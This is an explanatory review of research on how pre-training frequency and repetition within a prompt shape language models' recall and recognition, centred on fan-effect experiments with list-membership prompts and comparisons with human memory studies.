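# Training-data frequency and prompt frequency in the recall of language models

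## What counts as frequency and what counts as recall

A language model is a program that computes, from a stretch of text, the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot produces its answer by repeatedly picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and computing again. An answer can become more probable because its words were common in the text the model learned from, or because they keep appearing in the text it is currently processing. Researchers have varied one or both kinds of repetition, partly to find out whether a model had already stored a given answer or derived it while responding.

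A language model reads and writes tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. "Paris" is usually a single token, while a rare name such as Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, breaks into several. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine how probable it considers each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the program predicts each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The weights stay fixed when the model answers questions, and users can influence the answer only through the prompt, the text the model receives.

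Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". This is the memorised answer, the one the model gives from its weights when the prompt doesn't supply one. Adding the sentence "In this story, the capital of France is Lyon." before the prompt makes "Lyon" far more probable without changing the weights. "Lyon" is the in-context answer, and a prompt whose in-context answer differs from the memorised one is called a knowledge conflict. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model uses information in the prompt without any change to its weights, and in-weights learning when training stores a particular association.

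### Counting words and counting pairs

Training frequency is how often a word, a name or a pair of names occurs in the pre-training data. The choice between counting names and counting pairs matters a lot, because "France" can appear very often in the data while a particular fact about France hardly appears.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that named a trivia question's subject, its answer, and the two together. All three counts correlated with accuracy, but among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-name counts had no relation to accuracy. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar ordering inside the model. They measured how well one linear formula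 captures the internal step from a subject (France) to an object (Paris). That measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the two appeared together, 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the object's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Pair counts are still rough. A document can mention France and Paris without saying that one is the capital of the other. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their matched documents, 33% held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. A name that occurs a million times will also share documents with almost anything. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, correct for this by dividing the pair count by the count of the first term:

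P(Paris | France) = count(France and Paris together) / count(France)

Prompt frequency is how often a word, a fact or an outcome occurs in the text the model receives when it answers. A word can occur more often than any one pairing that includes it. If a prompt lists "The lawyer is in the park" and "The lawyer is in the church", the lawyer occurs twice, but each pairing of the lawyer with a place occurs once. Psychologists call the number of listed facts in which a person, object or place appears its fan.

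### Stand-ins for the training count

Counting how often something appears in training data requires access to the data, which most developers keep secret. Even when the data is open, counting takes a lot of computing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens behind two open OLMo 3 models, which took a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each. Many experiments therefore rely on a frequency proxy, which is easier to measure and should rise and fall with the count.

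The most direct proxy is a count from another corpus. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their pair counts in five corpora, and the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97. However, trivia questions ask about things that many websites cover, and different facts might well be frequent in the training data of a model trained mostly on court files. The other corpus also has to be text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares counts from Wikidata, a database of facts, with counts in an open training corpus and reports a correlation of only 0.29.

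Wikipedia page views are free and cover millions of names, but they measure public attention, and estimates of how well they track text vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their counts in the Pile, an open training corpus. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports 0.34 between page views and mentions in Wikipedia's own articles. Mozafari and colleagues found about 0.76 between page views and true training counts, but their sample held only the rarest and the most common names, which are easy to tell apart. The correlation fell to 0.41 within the common group and 0.10 within the rare group. Page views can therefore separate famous names from obscure ones, but they are poorly suited to ranking obscure names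 against each other. They can also mislead when interest in a place like Greenland jumps after the training data ends.

Another proxy for frequency is a token's position in the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Early positions therefore belong to frequent pairs. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that position is only a rough guide to frequency, because tokens at nearly the same position can differ a lot in frequency. For SmolLM, a small model with public training text, an estimate from a single trend line was off by 14 to 20% on average, while the paper's own method, which also models the spread around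 the trend, was off by about 6%.

A developer may also train the tokenizer on different text than the model. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges come from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), so the positions of those tokens reflect another company's data. A token's position in the vocabulary can suggest that "Paris" is common, but not whether "Paris" often appears with "France".

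The most remote proxy for training frequency is human judgement of typicality. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) describes the standard set of ratings, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. In it, 209 people rated 565 items in ten categories from 1 to 7 by how good an example each was. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, used these ratings to stand for what a model had absorbed in pre-training. But typicality is different from frequency. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that chickens are common but make poor examples of a bird. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, had already compared the ratings with word counts from the training text of BERT, an older Google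 model, and found no correlation. A real effect of typicality may therefore have nothing to do with training frequency.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

Recall means producing an answer, as in "What is the capital of France?" Recognition means judging whether an item appeared earlier, as in "Was France–Paris on the list?" *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) takes both terms from psychology. Recognition tests need foils, which are items that were not on the list. Experimenters often make foils by recombining parts of listed items. For example, a list with France–Paris and Spain–Madrid can give the foil France–Madrid.

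Language models can recognize a sentence before they can recall it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained models on sentences they had never seen. After a single pass, nearly all of them reliably gave the studied sentence a higher probability than a foil, but most needed three passes to complete a sentence from its first half. This makes sense because a recognition test offers two options, while a recall test requires the model to pick the right token from its whole vocabulary. A frequency effect on one may therefore not carry over to the other, and a paper's title may not show which was tested. The 2024 paper by Roberts and colleagues has "recall" in its title, but its models judged whether an item was present or absent.

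What counts as recall also depends on how one scores the answer. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Lyon 0.30, and after some extra text gives them 0.46 and 0.44. Accuracy doesn't change, because Paris is still the more likely answer. But the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, drop from 0.69 to 0.04, where zero means no preference. Cao and colleagues score recognition with the log-odds of "old" against "new". Log-odds don't measure how likely the two answers are overall. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same log-odds as 0.60 and 0.30, even though the model will then almost certainly give another answer.

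### Correlation, intervention and the crossed design

Training frequency and recall can be very highly correlated. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model gets it right. But common facts differ from rare ones in other ways, and they might be easier. Kandpal and colleagues found evidence against this, since human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. However, those annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the questions they found easy may not be easy for a model working from its weights. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that more text on a subject improves a model's ability to generalise about it, which would increase accuracy even if the model had not stored the particular answer.

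An intervention changes the training data and retrains the model. Kandpal and colleagues took a sample of questions, deleted every document matched to them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had matched many documents. Deleting that much text has side effects, and the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of OLMo 2 models from partway through pre-training, edited only the stretch of data just before a model first learned certain facts, and reran training on that stretch five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results. Replacing documents that contained both names in a fact, such as France and Paris, lowered accuracy on it, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always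 guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name, up to 44% of the data, eliminated the learning. So the pairings cause some of the learning, and something else in documents that mention either name causes the rest, though earlier data containing the same pair may also have contributed.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) use statistical adjustment instead of retraining. This takes much less compute, but it depends on a hand-drawn diagram of what causes what, and a cause missing from the diagram can distort the result.

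Prompt frequency does not have this problem. An experimenter can put a sentence in the prompt once or twenty times, choose at random which capital to repeat, and get the result in seconds.

To separate the two kinds of frequency, a design can cross them, with well-known and obscure capitals on one side and few and many repetitions on the other. The prompt should also contradict the memorised answer. If it keeps repeating that the capital of France is Paris, the weights and the prompt push the same way and nobody can tell which did the work. A false capital makes them push apart, as in the capital-city experiment of *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). In its simplest form the analysis would look like this:

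log [P(false capital) / P(true capital)] = a − b·T + c·N + d·T·N

Here T is the logarithm of the training count for the true pair, and N is the number of times the prompt states the false pair. The coefficient for training frequency is b, the coefficient for repetition is c, and d shows whether repetition works differently on well-known capitals. Only N is an intervention, because the experimenter chooses France and Palau but not how often each appears in the training data. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including the number of tokens in the capital's name. Controlling T as well would require training models from scratch on data with set frequencies.

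### Memorised and inferred answers

Asking whether training-data frequency or prompt frequency drives recall combines two questions, where the content of an answer came from and where the model's ability to use the prompt came from. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Zorvania, an invented country, is Quill, and the model answers "Quill". The content came from the prompt, since no training text contained it. The ability to use the prompt, however, always comes from training. A model with random weights would produce noise from the same prompt. Cao and colleagues describe one known mechanism that models acquire in training, the induction head, which finds an earlier passage matching the current tokens and copies what followed it.

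For the content question, both labels need a test. An answer counts as memorised if the model gives it when the prompt supplies none, and if it would have been less probable had the training data lacked the text that supports it. Anyone can run the first half by deleting the evidence from the prompt. The second half is what researchers call counterfactual memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines for a training example x as

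mem(x) = average accuracy on x with x in the training data − average accuracy on x without it

Estimating those averages normally takes many trained models. *TRAP* (2026) uses only two, but its estimate is noisy. Most experiments on large models run only the first half, so a correct answer may be an educated guess. Elazar and colleagues describe a model that has never read where Enrico Fermi was born and answers "Rome" because the name is Italian. That answer is correct and comes from the weights, even though the model never stored Fermi's birthplace.

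Memorisation is also distinct from frequency. In experiments with an artificial language, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that counterfactual memorisation could begin later for more frequent strings. A model can already predict such strings fairly well from the rest of the language, so training on the string itself improves the prediction less.

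An answer counts as inferred if it changes with the evidence in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. If Nice replaces Lyon in the opening sentence, for example, an inferred answer changes from Lyon to Nice. Inferred answers include those copied from the prompt and those worked out from what it implies. An answer can also depend on both the prompt and training. If the prompt says that the capital of France is where the Rhône meets the Saône, a model that answers "Lyon" has used both the prompt and geography it could only have learned in training.

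## Checking whether an item was in a list: one test for both kinds of frequency

Roberts and colleagues used the same yes-or-no question to study both kinds of frequency. They put a list in the prompt, asked a language model whether an item was on it, and measured the model's confidence in its answer. In one experiment, the items differed in typicality, which stood in for training frequency. In the other, people and places recurred in the list. They conclude that some models show the fan effect, a known pattern in human memory, and that the effect is consistent whether it comes from the training data or the prompt.

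### The fan effect in people

The psychologist John Anderson first reported the fan effect in 1974. He had people memorise 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared one, two or three times. According to *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983), participants practised until they could name every place for each person and every person for each place. Then they saw one sentence at a time and pressed a key to say whether they had studied it. The foils, or unstudied sentences, paired studied people and places in new combinations.

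Participants took 1.17 seconds on average to accept a studied sentence if its place appeared in only one sentence, and 1.25 seconds if it appeared in three. The time to reject a foil rose from 1.23 to 1.40 seconds. The number of sentences about the person had an effect of about the same size. People made few errors and usually corrected them at once, so a high fan mostly slowed them down.

In Anderson's explanation, a concept such as "lawyer" has a limited amount of activation to pass on to the facts attached to it. Each extra fact about the lawyer takes a share, so any one fact takes longer to reach the level needed for recognition. To reject a foil, people wait for a match and answer "no" if none arrives, and they wait longer when many facts are attached to the person or place.

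A high fan usually also means that a word occurred often, but Anderson separated the two by having people study some facts more often than others. For example, a farmer might appear in four places, with half of the study trials about him placing him in the house. People recognised that fact about as fast as a fact about a lawyer who appeared in only two places, each with half of the trials. Recognition speed depended on a fact's share of the encounters with that person. Practice also shrank the effect. Over 25 days of testing, in which people saw each sentence 600 times, recognition times for high-fan and low-fan sentences moved towards the same limit of 0.36 seconds.

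Those participants had learned all the facts in the laboratory, but Lewis and Anderson (1976), in *Interference with Real World Knowledge*, also tested facts that people already knew. Their participants studied up to four made-up facts about each of 20 famous people, such as "Napoleon Bonaparte was from India". They then had to answer "true" to any statement that was either true in reality or one of the made-up facts they had studied. The more made-up facts they had studied about a person, the longer they took to confirm a real fact, such as that Napoleon was an emperor.

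In a second experiment, some blocks contained only real-world facts and false statements, and participants knew this. Even then, 21 of 30 people responded more slowly to celebrities about whom they had studied four made-up facts than to those about whom they had studied none. Studying the made-up facts twice as often helped people recognise those facts faster, but had no visible effect on how quickly they recognised the true ones.

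Lewis and Anderson fitted a model in which old and new facts compete for the same activation. The time to find a true fact about a person is then

search time = (a / x) · (p + n/2)

Here n is the number of made-up facts about the person, x is the strength of the true fact in memory, p is the total strength of what people knew beforehand, and a sets the time scale. With the fitted values, four made-up facts add about 100 milliseconds. The model accounted for 98% of the variance between conditions, but some of its fitted values, taken literally, meant that participants had known nothing about each celebrity except the two true facts in the test. A rival model, in which people keep made-up facts in a separate store and sometimes search the wrong store first, accounted for 91%. So even in people, the slowdown doesn't prove that old and new facts share one store.

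The formula also implies that the more someone knows about a person, the longer it should take to retrieve any one fact. Anderson (1981), in *Effects of prior knowledge on memory for new information*, tested this with new facts about where people were. Participants were slower to recognise these facts if they had first read a paragraph about the person in the laboratory, for example about an invented lawyer who collected grandfather clocks. But they were fastest with well-known names like Ted Kennedy, the US senator. Long familiarity with a name is probably the nearest human counterpart of training frequency, and it went with faster retrieval.

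### Typical and untypical birds

Roberts and colleagues used typicality to connect the fan effect to pre-training. They cite a 1989 study by Silber and Fisher of COBWEB, a program that sorts items into categories, which found that fan effects were a special case of typicality effects. The idea is that a robin shares features with many other birds, so it is easier to confuse with them than a penguin is. Typicality usually helps people, who confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. The prediction is reversed when the question is whether a particular list included a robin.

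The experiment used the ten categories from Rosch's 1975 ratings, with about 60 items in each. For each category, the researchers picked half the items at random and listed each one once. The prompt for birds began with an instruction to answer "present" if the list contained the bird and "absent" if it did not. Next came a list of 27 birds, from toucan to wren, and two worked examples (magpie is present, kingfisher is absent). The prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "According to the list, robin is", and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word. No unlisted bird except the kingfisher appeared before the question, so differences in prompt frequency can't explain why a model gave "absent" a higher probability for one missing bird than for another.

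The six models were RoBERTa and GPT-2 from 2019, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B, all far weaker than current models. The researchers made 50 slightly altered copies of each model by injecting random noise and took the median answer. They repeated the experiment ten times for each category with new lists and new copies. This protects against a result that depends on a quirk of one exact set of weights, but it doesn't make the sample of models larger, because each model's 50 copies come from the same training.

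Anderson had found the fan effect in correct answers, so Roberts and colleagues wanted to analyse only the items that a model had judged correctly. They looked at the plotted probabilities, saw a distinct group of points above a certain level, and used that level as the cut-off for a correct answer. The cut-off was 0.35 for "absent" and 0.5 for "present" with Mistral, and 0.2 for both with SOLAR. They did not use the more obvious rule that the right word must be more probable than the wrong one. If SOLAR gave "absent" a probability of 0.25 for an unlisted item, the item would therefore count as correctly judged even if "present" got 0.6.

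For unlisted items above the cut-off, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability the more typical the item was, in a range of categories. For example, they would generally give "absent" a higher probability for a penguin than for a robin. The other four models showed no correlation stronger than 0.3, the threshold used here for "significant", though Llama-3 showed a slight trend in the same direction. This threshold is a rule of thumb for size, not a test against chance, and at 0.3 typicality accounts for only 9% of the variance in the probabilities. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weak and that it is unclear whether it leads models to wrong answers. The results for Mistral and SOLAR are also not independent, since SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral.

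For items that were in the list, however, Mistral was surer that an item was present the more typical it was, which is the opposite of a fan effect, and SOLAR showed no consistent direction. This surprised the researchers, who afterwards explained it by comparing the task to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is certain that it is there, whichever card it is, but someone who doesn't find it may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than a strange one. The fan effect would then appear only when there is some uncertainty about whether the item was in the list. That may be right for a model with the whole list in its prompt, but Anderson's participants knew their list by heart and were still slower to accept studied sentences with a high fan.

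Roberts and colleagues did not test a simpler explanation, which is that Mistral expects a list of birds to include robins. Such an expectation would raise the probability of "present" for robins whether or not the list contains them. Mistral would be less sure that a missing robin is absent and surer that a listed robin is present, and those are the two correlations it showed. Log-odds could separate this bias from real difficulty in telling listed items from unlisted ones. If L is the log-odds of "present" against "absent" for an item, then

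bias = [L(when listed) + L(when unlisted)] / 2

discrimination = L(when listed) − L(when unlisted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penguin scores +3 when listed and −3 when unlisted, while a robin scores +4 and −2. The difference is 6 for both birds, so the model tells listed from unlisted equally well, but a bias toward "listed" for the robin makes it less sure when the robin is missing. A fan effect should instead reduce the difference for typical items. Each item appeared on about half of the random lists, so the existing data could probably distinguish bias from a fan effect. The bias explanation fits SOLAR less well, because SOLAR had no consistent pattern for listed items.

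### People and places in the prompt

The second experiment varied the fan within the prompt and used only Mistral and SOLAR, the two models that had already shown an effect. The list contained 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", arranged in Anderson's pattern, with nine people appearing in one sentence each, four in two and three in three. The places followed the same distribution. The researchers drew occupations and places from pools of 20 each and assigned them at random for every trial, so a priest was no more likely to be in a church than in a bank. They therefore controlled the fan directly, which they could not do with how typical a robin is as a bird.

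Every list ended with an extra sentence that put the mechanic in the mall. The worked examples then stated that the mechanic was present in the mall and the pilot absent from the airport. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is". As before, the researchers compared the probabilities of "present" and "absent" and set the cut-offs from the plots, but all four cut-offs differ from those in the first experiment.

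| What varied | Model | Cut-off for "absent" / "present" | Confidence that an unlisted item is absent | Confidence that a listed item is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Mistral | 0.35 / 0.5 | Falls with typicality | Rises with typicality |
| Typicality | SOLAR | 0.2 / 0.2 | Falls with typicality | No consistent direction |
| Fan in the prompt | Mistral | 0.3 / 0.4 | Falls with the person's fan, and less strongly with the place's | No significant correlation |
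| Fan in the prompt | SOLAR | 0.45 / 0.4 | Falls with the person's fan, rises with the place's | No significant correlation |

A researcher who picks a cut-off after seeing the data can unintentionally choose the one that gives the clearest pattern. Roberts and colleagues plot the discarded points for the typicality experiment, but they calculate correlations only for the points above the cut-off. Correlations at several cut-offs, or with the ordinary rule that the more probable word is the answer, would show how much the results depend on this choice.

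For unlisted pairs, all the correlations with fan were statistically significant at the 1% level, including SOLAR's reversed result for places. SOLAR's confidence that the person in the pair wasn't there increased with the number of times the place appeared in the list.

The paper's statements about listed pairs don't fully agree. One passage reports that SOLAR's confidence in "present" fell as the fan of the place rose, but the next paragraph and the caption of the correlation chart say that no correlation for listed pairs was significant. Both can be true if SOLAR's correlation was negative but too weak to distinguish from chance, in which case it isn't evidence of a fan effect. The conclusion also describes the fan effect for places as disrupted in both models, while the results section reports a weaker effect in the usual direction for Mistral.

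Roberts and colleagues see the difference between people and places as another similarity to humans. They cite a 1991 study by Radvansky and Zacks, in which people were slower when one object was in several places but not when several objects shared a place. However, that study used objects, while Roberts and colleagues copied their material, people and places, from Anderson, who found effects of about equal size for the two. Neither human study found a reversal like SOLAR's.

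Another problem is that unlisted pairs cover a wider range of fans than listed pairs. Anderson's pattern uses 16 of the 20 occupations, so about four never appear in the list and have a fan of zero. If the word "doctor" is nowhere in the list, a model can reject "the doctor is in the park" without checking any pairing. Anderson's foils always recombined people and places from the studied sentences, so their fans ran from one to three. Roberts and colleagues calculate each correlation for unlisted pairs over fans from zero to three, and much of it could come from the difference between a missing word and one that appears once. Listed pairs can't have a fan of zero, and their narrower range makes a correlation harder to find, whatever the model's certainty. Cao and colleagues later tested a wider range of fans with invented names.

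The experiment also can't separate the fan of a word from its count, because if the lawyer is in three places, the word "lawyer" occurs three times. A prompt could separate them much as Anderson did with people, for example by stating three times that the lawyer is in the park.

### Does the source make no difference?

Roberts and colleagues say their results suggest that models may have more trouble judging whether an item is in a list when the item is frequent in the pre-training data. But the experiment measured typicality, which the same group had found to be unrelated to word counts in BERT's training text. Researchers could repeat the bird experiment on a model with open training data and use actual counts from that data instead of typicality ratings.

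The result of the bird experiment may not come purely from pre-training. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had people write down the attributes of category members and found that the most typical members share the most attributes with the others. This suggests an explanation that Roberts and colleagues did not test. Their example list includes a sparrow, a wren, a lark, a goldfinch and a bluebird. A robin resembles all of these, while a penguin resembles hardly any of them. When the model checks for a robin, these near matches could lower its confidence that the robin is missing. The model would still have learned in pre-training that robins resemble wrens, but the effect would also depend on which birds are in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues mention that typical items collide with others more easily, but they attribute the effect to typicality learned in pre-training.

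A list of mostly large birds, such as ostriches, flamingos and pelicans, would test this. It should make the model surer that a robin is missing and less sure that a swan is. If typicality itself is responsible, the choice of listed birds should make little difference. The ten random lists for each category already vary in this way, but random halves of one category may be too similar to give a clear answer.

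Even two identical downward slopes wouldn't prove that one mechanism produced both. The probability of "absent" could fall for robins because the model gives them a high probability of appearing on lists of birds, and for lawyers because the word "lawyer" matches several sentences in the prompt. Looking for a shared mechanism would take a crossed design, for example one that places people with common names and people with rare names in either one location or several. Anderson's 1981 study did something similar with human participants and found a smaller fan effect for invented characters they had already read a paragraph about. Roberts and colleagues varied typicality while each listed item appeared once, then varied the fan without measuring the typicality of the occupations, so their results can't show whether typicality and fan interact in a language model.

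## Recognising invented pairings seen only in the prompt

A language model is familiar with robins and lawyers before it reads any list. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Cao and colleagues removed most of that familiarity by listing facts that place invented objects in invented locations. They then asked a model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, whether particular pairings were old (on the list) or new. No training text contains these pairings, so the model can only recognise them from the prompt. GPT-4.1 rarely missed a listed pairing, but it also accepted many unlisted pairings, more often when the two names had appeared in many other facts.

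### 980 facts about things that don't exist

The experiment used fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. For each fan, the researchers generated 20 objects and 20 locations. An object with a fan of 7 appeared in seven facts, each with a different location. Each fact appeared once. This gave 20 facts at a fan of 1, 400 at a fan of 20, and 980 in total. The researchers ran the test five times with new names, giving 9,800 questions, half about listed facts and half about foils. The foils recombined names from the list, so a model could not reject one just because a word was missing from the list, as it could in the experiment by Roberts and colleagues.

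Training frequency is still not quite zero, because an invented name breaks into several tokens, and some of those are more common in training data than others. Using new random names in every run should average out most of this variation.

GPT-4.1 correctly recognised between 97.0% and 98.8% of listed pairs, regardless of fan. It wrongly accepted 16.9% of foils at a fan of 1 and 52.5% at the highest fan, 20, where its performance on foils was no better than chance.

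The researchers also recorded the log-odds of "old" against "new", which can change even when the recognition rate stays near 100%. For listed pairs, the average stayed between 6.6 and 8.3 (odds of roughly 700 to 1 and 4,000 to 1 in favour of "old"). For foils, the average rose from −4.7 to about 0, where the model has no preference.

These averages roughly separate discrimination from bias. The gap between listed pairs and foils shrank from at least 11.3 at a fan of 1 to at most 8.3 at a fan of 20, so the model became worse at telling them apart. The midpoint between the two averages rose from between 1 and 2 to between 3 and 4, so the model also leaned more towards "old" overall.

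Discrimination falls less steadily than false recognition rises. Cao and colleagues also calculated d′, a standard measure of the distance between the evidence for listed and unlisted items, in units of its spread. d′ was lower at a fan of 20 than at its peak, but it did not fall at every step in between.

The result agrees with Roberts and colleagues' earlier finding that only absent items show the effect. However, they measured falling confidence in correct answers, whereas the new experiment shows mistakes.

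### Why a new combination can look old

Suppose the list places an invented object, the trolk, in the morv, the plint and the sard. It also places the quass, the fep and the kiv in the venna. The question is whether the trolk is in the venna.

No fact contains both names, so the right answer is "new". But three facts mention the trolk and three others mention the venna, so six facts each match half of the question. The model will find nothing if it searches for a single complete match, but it will get a fairly large total if it adds up partial matches.

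Psychologists call theories of the second type global-matching models. In these, an item feels familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything on the list. A very simple version counts a complete match as 1 and a half match as a small number h. If both names have a fan of N, then

familiarity of a foil = 2·N·h

familiarity of a listed pair = 1 + 2·(N − 1)·h

With h set at 0.02 for illustration, the totals are:

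| Fan of both names | Half matches for a foil | Familiarity of a foil | Familiarity of a listed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.76 |

A model that answers "old" above a fixed level, say 0.7, would reject the foil at a fan of 4 and accept it at a fan of 20. It would accept the listed pair every time. Cao and colleagues consider this the better explanation of their results.

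However, the simple version also predicts that the evidence for listed pairs should rise about as much as the evidence for foils, because a higher fan adds the same amount to both totals (0.76 in this example). Instead, the average log-odds for foils rose by nearly 5, while those for listed pairs never differed by more than 1.7 between fans. Global matching could still be right if the model's log-odds level off once familiarity is high, but that is an extra assumption.

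Sensible guessing might also explain the asymmetry. An object listed in 20 locations is more likely to be in any particular location than an object listed in only one. If GPT-4.1 usually finds a listed pair directly, and otherwise guesses based on how many locations the object had, a higher fan would mostly affect its answers to foils. This resembles the card-deck explanation of Roberts and colleagues, in which uncertainty arises only when the search finds no match.

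### What ACT-R predicts

ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is a computer model of human cognition that grew out of Anderson's work. It turns his idea of limited activation into a formula for how strongly a name j points to a fact i:

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

Here fan_j is the fan of the name. *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory* explains that S is in principle the logarithm of the size of memory, though researchers usually pick a number large enough to keep the strengths positive. The subtraction makes sense because a name that appears in only a few facts is a good clue to each of them. If the trolk appears in one fact, it points to that fact with strength S, but if it appears in 20, it points to each with strength S − 3.0, since ln(20) is about 3.

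ACT-R therefore predicts that evidence for a listed pair weakens as its fan grows. This happens in people, who were slower and less accurate on studied sentences with a high fan in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*. But GPT-4.1's evidence for listed pairs stayed strong as their fan grew.

The formula makes no direct prediction about foils. Memory holds no fact that puts the trolk in the venna, so the two names have nothing to activate. ACT-R therefore needs a separate rule for when to answer "no". A rule based on waiting can explain why people reject high-fan foils slowly, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would accept half of them.

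The results count against ACT-R's formula as a complete account of GPT-4.1, but they don't rule out some dilution. Dilution could lower the evidence for listed pairs while growing familiarity raises it by about as much. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both models to the individual answers, which should help test this possibility.

Human results also vary more than the contrast suggests. Cao and colleagues use two older experiments for comparison. In Reder and Ross's 1983 experiment, people's false recognition rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, but correct recognition did not consistently drop. In Wickelgren and Corbett's 1977 experiment, false recognition rose and correct recognition fell from 98% to 90%. So false recognition rose in all three data sets, and correct recognition can hold steady in people as well as in language models.

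### Repeating a fact and reusing its parts

Stating five times that the trolk is in the morv raises the prompt frequency of "trolk" as much as placing the trolk in five locations, but it leaves the fan at 1. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of repeating whole facts separately, with a short list of 32 people and locations. They showed one fact two or five times and the others once. The repetition did not make the model less accurate on the other facts, which matches the usual result for human recognition.

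This is fairly weak evidence that repetition is harmless. Five copies of one fact add only four sentences to the list, and accuracy was already high. The test also leaves out the most useful comparison, a foil built from the repeated fact. If false recognition depends on how often a name occurs, stating five times that the trolk is in the morv should make the model more likely to accept that the trolk is in the venna. If it depends on how many different locations the trolk has, the extra copies should make no difference. The large experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because every fact appeared only once.

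Repeating a whole statement in the prompt can have a large effect when the model has to produce an answer. In *Memory vs. Context? (2026)*, open Pythia models of every size gave the in-context answer 85 to 97% of the time when the prompt included one extra copy of a false statement about a capital city.

In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) compared restating facts with adding competing ones. They wrote short passages about an invented fruit, fabric, martial art and astronomical object. Some versions restated each fact in different words, and another added a paragraph about a similar invented thing. For example, the passage on a fruit called the Mirelon could include a second fruit, the Quessaro, with its own colour and botanical name. They then gave multiple-choice questions to 201 people and 27 models,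 including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People heard each passage once and answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. One restatement raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and the competing paragraph lowered it by 5.2. Models that had the whole passage in the prompt were much more accurate, and neither change affected their accuracy much.

The researchers also forced models to answer from a small set of notes, such as a 60-word summary or four facts. Competing information then hurt the models more than it hurt people, but caused different mistakes. People accepted more false statements, up from 10.9% to 14.4%. The typical model accepted no more false statements but missed more true ones, probably because the competing facts had taken up space in its notes.

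This result may not contradict GPT-4.1's false recognition, because the tests used different foils. The false options in the fruit questions always contained details that the passage didn't mention. For example, the Mirelon's yellow colour comes from a pigment called nivellin and the Quessaro's colour comes from ossalin, but the false option was "thornellin", which appears in neither description. A foil like those in the GPT-4.1 experiment would have paired the Mirelon with ossalin. The passages were also under 230 words long, so they contained far fewer competing details than a list of 980 facts.

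### Nonsense strings

To test whether familiar words make recognition easier, Cao and colleagues replaced words in a list of 32 pairs with random letters and digits of the same length. "Library", for instance, became "s3mc01m". They replaced the people, the locations or both, and made the same changes in the questions. Accuracy ranged from 0.968 to 0.994, which suggests that a name's training frequency has little effect on whether a model can recognise it in a short list. This differs from people, who generally remember words better than nonsense.

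Word familiarity may matter more in harder conditions. Every name in this test had a fan of 1, and accuracy was already so high that familiar words could hardly improve it. The large experiment covered fans up to 20 but used only invented names. Running it with both ordinary words and nonsense strings would show whether familiar words reduce or increase false recognition. Even then, a nonsense string usually contains more tokens than a word, and those tokens can be common or rare, which also matters for copying.

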